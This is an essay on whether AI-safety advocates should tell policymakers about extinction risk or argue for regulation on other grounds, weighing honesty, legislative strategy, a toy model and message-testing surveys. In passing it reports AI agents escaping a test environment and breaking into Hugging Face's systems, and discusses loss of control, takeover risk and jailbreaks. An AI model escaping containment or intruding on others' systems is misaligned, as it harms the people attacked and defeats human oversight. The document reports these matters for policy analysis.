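# Telling policymakers about existential risk from AI, or arguing for regulation on other grounds: how the two strategies compare

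## Two ways to argue for AI regulation

Campaigners who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence give many reasons, including lost jobs, chatbots that harm children, help for terrorists who want to make a pathogen, and data centres' use of water and electricity. Some are most concerned that AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future. They disagree about whether to tell policymakers this. One camp wants advocates to name the danger and ask for a law that fits it, while the other thinks arguments about harms that people already recognise will achieve more.

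### The fear, and why it leads to calls for a halt

Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its long-term prospects. The worry about AI centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. People who fear it say that nobody yet knows how to make such a system pursue the aims its makers intended. If it pursued other aims, humans might become unable to direct, correct or shut it down (loss of control), and a system that could out-plan them could stop them from regaining control. Humanity could then die out because the system's aims were incompatible with human survival, even if the system had no malice.

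The demand for a halt comes from the last step of the argument about superintelligence. With most products, a legislature can wait for the first injuries and then tighten the rules, but someone who accepts this argument thinks the first serious failure could be too catastrophic to recover from. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), written by critics of this outlook, fairly summarises the reasoning that superintelligent systems would respond too fast and too cleverly for anyone to beat them, so governments have to act beforehand. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced systems until researchers have good grounds to think work can resume without catastrophe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement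 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that would stop dangerous advances and leave today's safe applications alone. Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, thinks governments could agree to a prohibition because no state gains from a technology that nobody controls.

Most AI experts in academia and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI poses an imminent danger to the whole human species, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026). An advocate who has half an hour with a legislator therefore has to decide whether to spend it on a claim the legislator may have heard experts dismiss.

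### Direct, adjacent-grounds and mixed advocacy

Direct advocacy means asking for regulation and giving existential risk as a main reason. The clearest example is ControlAI, a British nonprofit that also works in Washington. It wants a global ban on superintelligence, and by March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers, according to the *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (2026). ControlAI says on the page about its American work that it does not support any policy that fails to address extinction risk, such as a moratorium on data centres.

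That refusal loses ControlAI potential allies. Leahy and Alfour explain its reasons in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*. If the United States banned new data centres, companies could still use existing ones, build abroad, or invest in better algorithms. To show how much algorithmic progress can achieve, they cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost around $43,000 to train, and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. They add that a ban by the United States alone would weaken it against China. Much of their case is about national security, but it still counts as direct advocacy because they tell the reader that they fear extinction and that this fear decides which policies they will back.

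Adjacent-grounds advocacy means asking for regulation on grounds such as jobs or child safety when the advocate's motive is existential risk. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, recommends something close to this. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a paper from Seismic and two partner organisations, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) advise campaigners to begin with jobs and children, the themes that did best in their message test. They expect worry about jobs or chatbots to raise the salience of AI, meaning its rank among the problems that voters think important. This would put pressure on legislators to pass rules on testing before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblowers, which could later be used against catastrophic risks too. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that the process could stop early, with only an age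 limit for chatbots.

They also state the final aim in print, so anyone who reads the paper knows it, but a parent who sees only the campaign's leaflet about chatbots and children does not.

Adjacent-grounds advocacy is hard to recognise from the outside because it is defined partly by motive. If a trade union and a group that fears extinction printed the same leaflet about jobs, only the group that fears extinction would be practising it. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, ask for clear responsibility for the harm AI does, and they think that talk of existential threats distracts from it. They are not practising adjacent-grounds advocacy, because accountability is their actual concern.

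Mixed advocacy means arguing on other grounds while also disclosing the concern about existential risk. On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the Senate that AI could escape human control and threaten humanity's existence. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) records that he also spoke of jobs, privacy, children's well-being and democratic institutions. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reports that his ultimate concern was the future of humanity, which puts the speech close to direct advocacy. A commenter on the 2023 forum post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* defends a weaker form of mixed advocacy, which is to talk loudly about near-term policies and mention existential risk only as far as is politically useful at the time. Listeners might well miss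 the concern about existential risk in that kind of advocacy, whereas Sanders made it clear.

### The debate since 2023

The choice became practical in 2023, when prominent researchers and the heads of AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Until then, and for some time after, the movement spoke mostly to elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer describes how rich backers from the technology industry spent hundreds of millions of dollars over about a decade persuading laboratories, universities, think tanks and government that the danger was real. By April 2026 the movement was paying YouTube and TikTok creators to reach the public, and some of the videos it backed left out the direst forecasts.

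Both camps set out their positions at length in 2025. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, Soares answers with a firm no. The Seismic paper followed in November.

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September a warning from Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, reached a very wide audience. Fortune (2026) attributed its spread partly to the Hugging Face attack and partly to existing anxiety about data centres and jobs. If that is right, everyday worries had made people more receptive to the direct warning, and the two strategies are less separate in practice than in theory.

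*The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills to ban superintelligence introduced that same month in the United States and Britain. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (Axios, 2026). His bill and its companion in the House went to committee. He intends to reintroduce it in January 2027, when he will have a Senate majority behind him, according to *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026). Legislators who now hear about extinction from a lobbyist have also heard about it from a colleague on the Senate floor, so reports from 2023 or 2024 of how legislators received the subject describe different circumstances.

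### Emphasis, withholding, misleading and lying

Soares objects to people who hide their views and talk instead about job loss, bioterrorists or the water that cools data centres. Trippenbach and colleagues tell campaigners to start with jobs. Hiding a view is different from starting with another topic, but the debate tends to treat four such acts as the same.

One way is to choose which true concern to emphasize. An advocate who spends twenty minutes on jobs and ten on extinction has done nothing worse than this, because nobody can tell a legislator everything. Soares accepts this, since he grants that job loss and bioterrorism are real issues and that stressing the overlap between problems can win support.

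An advocate who never mentions extinction is withholding a motive. Misleading with a true statement goes further, because the advocate expects the listener to draw a false conclusion from it. For example, "I came because workers in this district are frightened" may be true, but it may leave a senator believing that a retraining fund would satisfy the speaker. An advocate lies by saying something they believe is false, such as "I have no other concern."

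It is hard to tell when withholding a reason becomes misleading, because silence misleads only when listeners assume they have heard all the reasons, and people disagree about how often listeners do. *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* calls it dishonest to propose rules for the sake of existential risk and present them as something else, but allows that honest arguments which omit existential risk "might be fine if made extremely carefully". A later note on the post warns that it no longer fully represents the author's views. The commenter who defends the faint mixture thinks the worry about seeming dishonest is unrealistic, because people in public life say things out of allegiance all the time and everyone knows it.

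If an advocate would still demand the same law after the stated problem was solved, and the legislator assumes otherwise, the advocate has misled the legislator, even if each sentence was accurate.

### Four witnesses for one data-centre limit

Suppose that a state senate committee is considering a cap on the size of new data centres, and that four people come to support it. All four fear superintelligence. They see the cap as a brake, for reasons like those in an article in the online magazine Persuasion: the data centres behind powerful AI draw as much power as small cities and show up on satellite images, so governments can find them and intervene. (Leahy and Alfour would reply that the brake does not work, but the example doesn't depend on that.)

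Ana tells the committee that the data centres will drain the local aquifer, and that their computers could help build an AI that kills everyone. This is mixed advocacy. She believes both claims, so neither is a pretext and nobody can fairly call her dishonest. But a senator who finds the second claim absurd may stop listening to the first.

Ben talks only about the aquifer, which he cares about and which is part of why he came. A pretext is a stated reason that the speaker does not hold, or that played no part in the speaker's decision, so Ben is not using the aquifer as a pretext, though he has withheld another motive. An opponent who finds his old essay on extinction can accuse him of hiding his real reason. Ben can answer that he believed everything he said, but how well that answer works depends on whether the committee thought the aquifer was his only reason.

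Carla reads out the same testimony as Ben, but she does not care about the aquifer at all and is using water as a pretext. If her figures are correct and she has said nothing about her own feelings, she has not strictly lied. She has still led the committee to believe that she came out of concern about water, and it would be fair to call her dishonest.

David also talks about water. When a senator asks whether he has any other reason for wanting the cap, he says no. That answer is a lie even if he cares about the aquifer and that concern helped bring him to the hearing. In that case, though, he has not used a pretext, whereas Carla did use one but did not quite lie.

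A transcript would not show the difference between Ben and Carla. A journalist who discovers that both belong to a group worried about extinction will probably write about them in the same paragraph, and Carla's insincerity will hurt Ben's reputation. Ben's position also lasts only until somebody asks him the senator's question. He must then disclose, lie, or decline to answer and look evasive.

A developer could put Ben in a difficult position simply by offering a cooling system that uses no fresh water. Ana's other reason is already on the record, but Ben would have to give way or offer a reason that the committee has never heard from him. The 2023 forum post describes the same problem with jailbreaks, tricks that make a chatbot break its safety rules. Once companies have fixed jailbreaks, legislators who agreed to wait will expect the economic benefits, and the advocate will have to explain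 that they still can't have them, for a completely different reason.

### Audiences and outcomes

The term "policymakers" covers people with different roles. Legislators vote on bills and answer to voters and donors. Their staff check claims, write the briefings and often decide who gets a meeting. Agency officials can apply a law only for the purposes it sets out, so a statute about water gives them little ground to act on anything else. Some officials may respond to a warning about dangerous capabilities by wanting those capabilities, as the 2023 post predicts intelligence agencies will. Voters don't write laws, and Trippenbach and colleagues argue that elites and institutions settle an issue without them when it has low salience.

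An argument can succeed with one audience and fail with another. Soares recalls a dinner at which guests raised AI-assisted terrorism and an elected official replied that he had a much more urgent fear, that self-improving AI would wipe out humanity. Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would move them to act, and existential risk came last.

The results also differ in kind: belief, support for a policy, and action. Belief is the easiest to measure. After a talk and discussion on AI at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI developed unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Those figures cover one audience and don't measure what its members did next. Public support for a policy is separate from belief, since people can support a policy without any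 view on extinction. For example, 70% of Americans oppose AI data centres in their own area, according to a Gallup poll that Giella cites. Action, which campaigners call mobilisation, is rarer than support. It means that people sign, write, march or vote because of the issue.

The next question is whether a bill becomes law, which neither chamber's superintelligence bill had done by late 2026. After that, the law's content matters. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House bill would ban AI that surpasses human cognitive abilities in most fields or that could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place. An age limit for chatbots would also be an AI law, but it would do none of this. The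 last question is whether the law would survive a change of majority, industry lobbying, a technical fix for its stated problem, or the exposure of a motive its supporters had not disclosed.

Much of the disagreement between the two camps is about which of these results count as success. People who think any AI regulation builds the capacity for more will welcome a popular and durable law about water, but those who think only a ban on superintelligence averts the danger may see it as a defeat, because legislators will believe they have dealt with AI.

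## The arguments for each strategy

In 2023 Mikhail Samin, who explains AI risk to the public and policymakers, argued in *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* that AI laws passed for reasons other than extinction risk can make extinction harder to prevent. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares gave their own reasons for speaking plainly about the risk. Opponents of this strategy think a government that has never regulated AI has to start with something small.

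### Why a law passed for other reasons could fail

Samin argues that advocates want to prevent a catastrophe, and that slowing AI down is only a proxy for that, because AI could slow down without a catastrophe becoming less likely. If a law delayed superintelligence from 2029 to 2031, and researchers still couldn't control it in 2031, then on Samin's view everyone would die two years later than they otherwise would have. He admits that some people would value the two years, but he thinks a better chance of survival is worth far more than a short delay, given how many people could live in the future. Readers who give little weight to people not yet born may disagree, since two more years for eight billion people is a large benefit.

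He then applies this to rules against jailbreaks and bioweapons. In his example, OpenAI spends $2 billion on preventing jailbreaks, while Anthropic sells a service that strips dangerous biology out of training data. Both companies obey the law and keep training larger systems until one of the systems escapes control. Samin thinks these are good rules, but he objects that they stop constraining a company once it has solved the stated problem.

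That complaint applies to some rules more than others. If a law bans models that users can jailbreak, a company can escape the ban by fixing that weakness. Trippenbach and colleagues hope to win independent audits through a campaign about jobs and children. Audits are more adaptable, because an auditor can test for whatever the statute lists. Whether they help prevent extinction depends on whether legislators later add that risk to the list.

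Samin expects that changing a law's purpose after it passes will be hard. An advocate has to keep policymakers listening when they no longer need advice, convince them that a second and much larger danger exists, and keep their goodwill once they realise that the advocate had it in mind all along. Everyone whose consent an amendment requires then has to agree, including people who backed the law for its stated purpose and think it is working. AI companies will oppose the change.

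Samin's stronger claim, that such laws can be worse than nothing, holds only if a weak law makes a strong one harder to pass than it would have been with no law at all. The difficulty of amending a law isn't enough to show this, since a law that simply failed to reduce the risk would only have wasted some of the advocates' effort. A weak law could make a strong one harder to pass if legislators feel they have already dealt with AI, or if an agency becomes attached to the purpose in its statute. But it could also make a strong law easier to pass, and Samin gives no historical cases that would settle which effect to expect.

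Samin's other premises explain why he expects the argument from extinction to work. He guesses that politicians who tried to stop a technology have either lost or seen their countries lose. If so, a government will forbid a valuable technology only when it hears an argument that nobody could have made about earlier civilian technologies. People have complained for two centuries that machines take jobs, but they did not say that machines such as the power loom would kill everyone. Samin also thinks politicians can follow the argument if someone explains it, and that advocates need to persuade only certain groups of people, each of whom knows that the others are worried too, rather than a whole legislature. One commenter on the post adds that Michael Cohen had already spoken in the House of Commons, in January 2023, about the possibility of AI killing everyone. The commenter thinks that playing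 down the danger when policymakers ask about it only makes them more dismissive.

Samin has a smaller worry that advocates who argue on other grounds may be talking about a field they don't know. He had seen a campaign page which predicted that criminals would probably use AI to hack everything, shut down the internet and cause society to collapse. He thought a cybersecurity expert would have told a policymaker that the campaigners didn't know their subject, partly because defenders can use the same AI to find and repair flaws. The campaigners changed the page after he spoke to them. The worry also applies to direct advocates, since Samin thinks many people who campaign about extinction cannot explain the technical argument.

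### Yudkowsky and Soares's four reasons

Yudkowsky and Soares first argue that listeners are good at spotting dishonesty. If an advocate argues about bioterrorism but considers it secondary, the argument will sound slightly wrong, and the listener will decide that the advocate is confused or hiding something. Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, applies this to advocates' policy requests. Someone who believed that everyone was about to die would not ask for annual reports, so the request looks "fishy". He has in mind SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, although a friend who helped draft it thinks it failed because it was slightly too controversial.

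The mismatch Soares describes is easiest to notice when a speaker names a huge danger and then asks for very little, which is an argument against timid direct advocacy. Ben, the witness who talked only about the aquifer, gave the senators nothing to compare his request with, and they could have found him entirely convincing. Carla is at greater risk of seeming unconvincing, because she doesn't care about water and may handle follow-up questions badly, though she might do perfectly well if she were well briefed.

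Their second reason is that the indirect approach is probably unnecessary. Soares says frank conversations with officials go better than conversations about deepfakes. In *A case for courage*, he also reports that he and Yudkowsky asked about seven national security professionals to endorse their book. Five gave strong praise, a sixth gave a qualified statement and the seventh had no time. In *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, Alfour (2026) says the people who advised ControlAI to keep to current issues "were wrong", and points to 112 British lawmakers who support ControlAI's campaign.

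All of this comes from people who already favoured the direct approach, and praise or a signature commits an official to less than a vote does. Soares concedes that members of Congress who praised the book in private would not endorse it in public, and that some of his friends suspect officials tell him what they think their supporters want to hear.

The third reason is that the other problems have different solutions, which is close to Samin's point about jailbreaks. Yudkowsky and Soares add that their friends in policy have talked about AI-assisted bioterrorism for years without achieving anything that would prevent superintelligence. By late 2026, advocates who talked about existential risk directly had not secured a law that would prevent it either, though they had been trying for less time.

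The last reason is that time is short. In 2025 the heads of AI companies said that AI could outperform human AI researchers within one to four years. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, gives the end of 2028 as his median estimate for the full automation of AI research, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). If he is right, American advocates have roughly one more two-year Congress to work with. A strategy that needs two laws in succession would probably run out of time. A direct campaign might too, if most legislators have yet to hear the argument. The deadline therefore favours direct advocates only if legislators can change their minds quickly about an unfamiliar danger.

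### What Samin has said since

Samin changed his position soon after he published. In a comment on his own post, he reported that he had talked to people who work in policy and now thought mixed advocacy might be fine, with advocates raising other risks to gain access to policymakers and then talking about existential risk as well.

Most of his other revisions concerned method. He had come to think that approaching policymakers on any topic was risky without experienced colleagues and legal advice, and that with many of them it worked better to bring a draft bill and discuss the reasons for it. He also warned against reading much into a polite meeting, because officials are nice to anyone who might become important. He suggested tracking how much help they give that takes real effort.

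A second note on the post says that neither the post nor the comment fully represents his views any longer, but doesn't explain what changed. The nearest thing to a later statement is *How to be convincing when talking to people about existential threat*, from November 2025, which gives advice on private conversations. He still tells people to be honest about extinction and still expects dishonesty to backfire. He adds a strategic argument for honesty: if both sides used misleading arguments, the companies would win because they can spend far more on them. The piece does not revisit whether laws passed on other grounds do harm, so citing him today for the claim in his 2023 title would be a mistake.

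### The case for familiar harms and small rules

Several people who replied to Samin in 2023 thought that a flawed law could still be a good start. One wanted politicians to get used to treating AI as an unsafe industry that needs oversight. Another stressed that working on ordinary AI policy gives advocates knowledge and contacts that would help them when they later ask for more. A first law can also create things that a stronger law would need, such as inspectors who know how to test a model, or a register of large data centres. In an emergency, a government that already had inspectors could widen their remit within weeks, without first having to hire and train them.

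Advocates can support these measures without hiding their views on existential risk. Kokotajlo says openly that he expects humans to lose control of AI if the race continues, and he recommends chip tracking, whistleblower protection and more AI expertise in government as steps towards a deal between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until about 2040.

The argument about contacts sometimes favours discretion. A commenter on *Samin’s Shortform* defends the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places fellows in policy jobs, and argues that an equivalent body openly devoted to existential risk could not place fellows as successfully. The commenter also reports that Michael Dickens, who reviewed Horizon, found its work not very relevant to existential risk and thought it 55% likely to be harmful overall. Contacts made this way reduce the risk only if the fellows or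 their colleagues later use their positions to do so.

Defenders of the adjacent approach also think legislators respond mainly to what already worries their voters. One reply to Samin points out that politicians work on short electoral cycles, while most of them see existential risk as a long-term problem. Voters already worry about deepfakes, so a bill that dealt only with extinction would need far more political capital than one that covered both. *Effective persuasion for AI alignment risk* covers powerful people in general. Advocates often tell a story in which an AI rapidly improves itself and turns the world into paperclips, and the paper predicts that this kind of analysis won't move influential people, because they respond to arguments about power. That is a good criticism of the paperclip story, but an advocate could answer it while still talking about existential risk, by telling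 a minister that a superintelligence would take power away from ministers.

Voters may be hard to rouse too. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026) reports that PauseAI, an international group that campaigns on extinction, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, held in London in February 2026. The essay is about what to say first, and even ControlAI partly agrees with it on that. ControlAI's *Talking to friends and the public* tells supporters to begin with concerns the listener already has, and offers climate change as a comparison. The difference is that ControlAI wants its supporters to get to extinction in the same conversation.

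Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), where "normies" means ordinary people outside the movement, was published after a violent attack whose motive it traces to writing about AI doom. It suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of sounding the alarm before building a broad coalition through which frightened and angry people could act politically. If so, a movement that leads with extinction risks provoking violence in a way that a union campaigning about jobs does not. But people can build a broad coalition without hiding their motives, so the argument supports mixed advocacy as much as silence about extinction.

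Small rules look most useful if the danger arrives gradually, because smaller accidents would come first and a government that already had rules and inspectors could respond to them. A commenter on Samin's post gives two reasons to expect a gradual arrival. An AI would need people to run power stations and repair machines, so it would have to cooperate until robots could replace them. Systems trained on human writing might also be less single-minded than the AI in the paperclip story.

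In the commenter's invented example, there is an 80% chance that the danger comes slowly. Small rules work half the time if it does and never if it comes fast, so their overall chance of success is 40%. A rival strategy with a 5% chance in either case looks much worse. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the figure of one half. If small rules worked only 6% of the time in the slow case, their overall chance would be 4.8%, just below the rival's.

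Samin replied that accidents would lead governments to pass some rules, but also to spend money on systems whose capabilities had just been demonstrated. He doubted that officials would see the AI itself as a possible adversary unless somebody explained it to them. He also asked what an advocate gains by waiting. If government experts have checked an advocate's claims about biology and found them sound, why would mentioning extinction now make them harder to persuade later? The commenter wrote that advocates should raise existential risk right away, to prepare people for a later accident, so the two nearly agreed on disclosure. They still disagreed about how much the first laws can achieve.

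### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

Legislators often vote for the same law for different reasons. *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how people can agree on a rule or a result without agreeing on the theory behind it. Three people might vote for a law protecting an endangered species, one because humans have duties to nature, another because the species keeps an ecosystem stable, and a third because it might yield a medicine. Sunstein thought such agreements were often good, because a society that had to settle its deepest disagreements before acting would rarely act. He also thought people who lose an argument over a particular rule can accept the result more easily if nobody has also declared their whole outlook mistaken.

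Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the gap* (2021). Some researchers worked on present harms such as biased algorithms, others on the long-term dangers of much more capable systems, and each group tended to see the other as a distraction. Stix and Maas proposed that the two groups cooperate on selected policies that both had reason to want, while each kept its own perspective.

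This is a strong defence of working with people who don't fear extinction, but a weaker one of concealing that fear from them. Stix and Maas are describing groups that know they disagree and can therefore anticipate where their cooperation will end. A water charity that supports a cap on data centres alongside Ana knows that she will still want the cap after engineers have solved the cooling problem. If the charity works with Ben instead, it may expect the alliance to last.

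Soares accepts the open version. In a footnote to *A case for courage*, he says an advocate can tell a senator what they believe, invite questions, and meanwhile work with the senator wherever their interests overlap. Direct advocates can therefore join such agreements too, though ControlAI would insist that the policy address extinction risk.

### Do insincere reasons wrong the listener?

Samin and Soares mostly warn that dishonesty will be found out. Some political philosophers think insincere reasons are objectionable even if nobody notices. Their discussion grew out of the idea of public reason, mainly associated with John Rawls, that laws binding everyone should rest on reasons all reasonable citizens could accept. In *The Sincerity of Public Reason* (2011), Micah Schwartzman concludes that people must also believe the reasons they offer.

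He argues that people debate laws partly to find out whether the laws are any good. If I give a reason I don't believe, refuting it gives me no grounds to change my mind, because my support never depended on it, and my real reason goes untested. If a senator spent a week proving to Carla that the aquifer was safe, Carla would still want to cap data centres because of superintelligence, and the senator would have learned nothing about whether that was a good reason for a cap.

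Schwartzman's requirement is milder than it may sound because it concerns only belief. Ben meets it if he thinks the threat to the aquifer would justify the cap by itself, but not if he privately thinks the water problem calls only for better cooling. Even Carla could meet it if she believes that draining an aquifer is a sufficient reason for the cap but doesn't care about it herself. Robert Audi, writing about religion in politics, argues for a stricter requirement, that citizens who support a coercive law should have a secular reason strong enough to motivate them. Carla would not meet a similar requirement for the reasons she gives in public, because those reasons don't motivate her.

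One reply is that an argument should be judged on its merits. If Carla's figures are right, the senators have learned something true about the aquifer, whatever her reason for coming to the hearing. Jon Elster, a political theorist, goes further with what he calls the civilising force of hypocrisy: people who have to pretend to care about the public good must support proposals that plausibly serve it, or the pretence fails. Both are good replies where the water is concerned, but they leave the argument about superintelligence unexamined, and the committee needs that argument to judge whether the cap is strict enough.

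An advocate might also argue that human survival matters more than candour, so a misleading speech seems justified if the danger is as great as they believe. But public debate exists partly to check such beliefs, and any group certain of a looming disaster could use the same argument, even if it were mistaken.

A religious believer may offer a secular reason because citizens who don't share the faith cannot accept the real one. Advocates worried about extinction don't have this problem, because senators already accept that extinction would be terrible. Senators doubt whether AI could cause it, but they can investigate that question. Rawls also allowed people to argue from premises they don't share, if they say so openly. An advocate can tell a committee, "My main worry is loss of control, but if yours is water use, this cap will help with that too."

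### Warnings that make AI attractive

Anyone who warns policymakers about AI also tells them that AI is powerful, and Samin thinks intelligence agencies will pay far more attention to the power than to the warning. For example, if advocates ask for controls on computing power because criminals could otherwise use AI to break into any network, an official may conclude that the state should have such a system before the criminals do.

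The objection also applies to direct advocacy. Transformer's article says that the writing about AI doom that lay behind the 2026 attack had earlier inspired Sam Altman to found OpenAI. Soares describes an interview that J.D. Vance, the American vice-president, gave shortly after reading *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo and others that ends in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends took this to mean that Vance was set on racing, but Soares was encouraged that Vance had engaged with the real problem.

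In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI at least as capable as humans. This doesn't show that safety advocates caused the race, because commissioners whose job is to watch China have their own reasons to want powerful technology, and anyone could see that AI systems were becoming more capable.

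The grounds an advocate chooses affect the risk that governments will want the technology for themselves. Arguments about children or water give a defence ministry no reason to want it. Someone who talks about bioweapons or hacking, however, is describing a weapon, and the natural response is to keep it away from enemies while building it at home. Samin says governments see AI as a gun that also produces money. They understand the need to keep the gun from bad actors, but they don't realise it could turn on its owner unless somebody explains that. Browne similarly argues that no state gains from a technology nobody controls. An advocate who raises existential risk directly therefore has to establish early in the conversation that nobody can yet control superintelligence. Otherwise, an official may remember only that the system would be immensely powerful and see that as a reason to build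 one.

### A model with invented numbers

The dispute is partly about quantities, and a small model shows which ones matter. All its numbers are invented. One point means removing one per cent of the total existential risk from AI.

Suppose a direct campaign has a 5% chance of getting its law enacted, and the law would remove 40% of the risk. Its expected benefit is 5% of 40, or 2 points. Suppose an adjacent campaign has a 40% chance of getting a law that removes 3% of the risk, for an expected benefit of 1.2 points. It also has a 30% chance of being exposed, which would lose 2 points, as much as the direct campaign's expected benefit. That risk of exposure lowers the adjacent campaign's expected benefit by 0.6 points, to 0.6.

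On these figures the direct campaign is worth more than three times as much. But they assume that the adjacent law stays as it is. Let *f* be the chance that, once enacted, it is later strengthened until it removes 40% of the risk like the direct law. Strengthening adds 37 points, so the adjacent campaign is worth

0.40 × (3 + 37*f*) − 0.6 = 0.6 + 14.8*f* points.

That equals 2.0 when *f* is about 9.5%. According to Samin, advocates who want to re-aim a law must keep their access to policymakers, convince them of the larger danger, keep their goodwill after the surprise, and get everyone to consent to the amendment. If these four steps were independent and equally hard, advocates would need about a 56% chance of succeeding at each to reach 9.5% overall, which sounds difficult but possible.

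The break-even point moves a long way when the other inputs change:

| Assumption changed | Direct campaign | Adjacent campaign, if never strengthened | Break-even *f* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.6 | 9.5% |
| Exposure costs nothing | 2.0 | 1.2 | 5.4% |
| Direct law has a 2% chance | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4% |
| Direct law has a 10% chance | 4.0 | 0.6 | 23% |
| Adjacent law removes 7% of the risk | 2.0 | 2.2 | Adjacent is already ahead |
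| Adjacent law blocks a later strong law | 2.0 | −0.2 | 14.9% |

In the last row, the adjacent law eliminates a separate 5% chance that someone else's strong law would have passed. That takes away another 0.8 points and makes the adjacent campaign worse than doing nothing, which is what Samin feared in 2023. In the row above, the adjacent campaign would come out ahead without any later strengthening if a law about jobs or children removed just 7% of the risk instead of 3%.

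The ranking of the two campaigns doesn't depend on the total size of the risk. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and someone who puts it at 90% would rank them in the same order if they agreed on the chance of passing a direct law, the effect of a weak law, and the chance of strengthening that weak law later.

Mixed advocacy can beat both the direct and the silent campaign on plausible inputs. Suppose that disclosing the concern about extinction cuts the chance of enactment from 40% to 30% but removes the expected loss from exposure. If the chance that the law is later strengthened is 5% either way, the mixed campaign is worth about 1.5 points and the silent one 1.3, so both lose to the direct campaign. But Samin's argument about surprise implies that disclosure raises this chance, because legislators who knew about the larger concern from the start should be readier to act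 on it later. If disclosure raised the chance to 15%, the mixed campaign would be worth about 2.6 points and beat the direct one.

The model's invented numbers are hard to replace with better ones. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) estimates how far political will might lower the risk of an AI takeover. He puts the risk at 7% under Plan A, which has strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, and at 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Moving from Plan E to Plan A would therefore remove about 90% of the risk, far more than the 40% in the model. These are one researcher's guesses, and he has since raised his figure for Plan A to about 19%. Kokotajlo, who helped write a later version of Plan A, thinks about 15% of the futures in which it happens still end in total catastrophe. He and his co-authors give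 something like it a 5–20% chance of happening.

Those figures support the claim that strong political action would be very valuable, but they don't measure how much a year of lobbying, on any grounds, changes the chance that it happens. Greenblatt himself concluded that most effort should go into his Plans C and D, which depend on what people inside AI companies do in the months before a takeover becomes possible.

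## Survey experiments: which arguments move the public

Researchers can test part of this dispute by showing members of the public different arguments about AI and comparing their reactions. One study in the United States and one in Britain tested which of AI's harms would make people act, and extinction came last in both. Other experiments measured what people believe or worry about, and their results are more favorable to mentioning existential risk.

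### Eighteen messages and 1,063 Americans

Trippenbach and colleagues ran their message test online on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make the respondent most likely, and which least likely, to take an action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. The researchers weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

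Pollsters call this method best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. It makes people choose between messages, because people who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks. Each answer also gives researchers several comparisons. If someone sees messages on jobs, children, inequality and extinction, and picks jobs as best and extinction as worst, the researchers learn which message that person prefers in five of the six possible pairs, all except children against inequality. In the simplest version, a message's score is the number of times people chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst, all divided by the number of times they saw it.

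Messages about jobs did best, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, while respondents were more likely to pick inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but in their detailed results it came last or second-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

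The scores show only how the messages compare with one another. Every question has a best and a worst answer, so one of the six themes must come last even if all of them would move many people to act. Suppose 40% of people would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 35% after reading about extinction. The test could produce the same ranking if the figures were 4% and nearly zero, but extinction would be a good campaign theme only in the first case.

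An average can also hide a committed minority. If the extinction argument strongly moved 5% of American adults and had no effect on the rest, it could still rank last on average. But that 5% is about 13 million people, and few protest movements have ever had that many active supporters.

The test also relied on people's guesses about what would move them, and such guesses can be wrong. LSE's *How climate movements can use social media* reports an experiment that randomly varied Facebook advertisements for local talks by the climate protest group Extinction Rebellion. Blunt calls to act did better than polite requests, even though people in earlier focus groups had said they preferred the polite ones.

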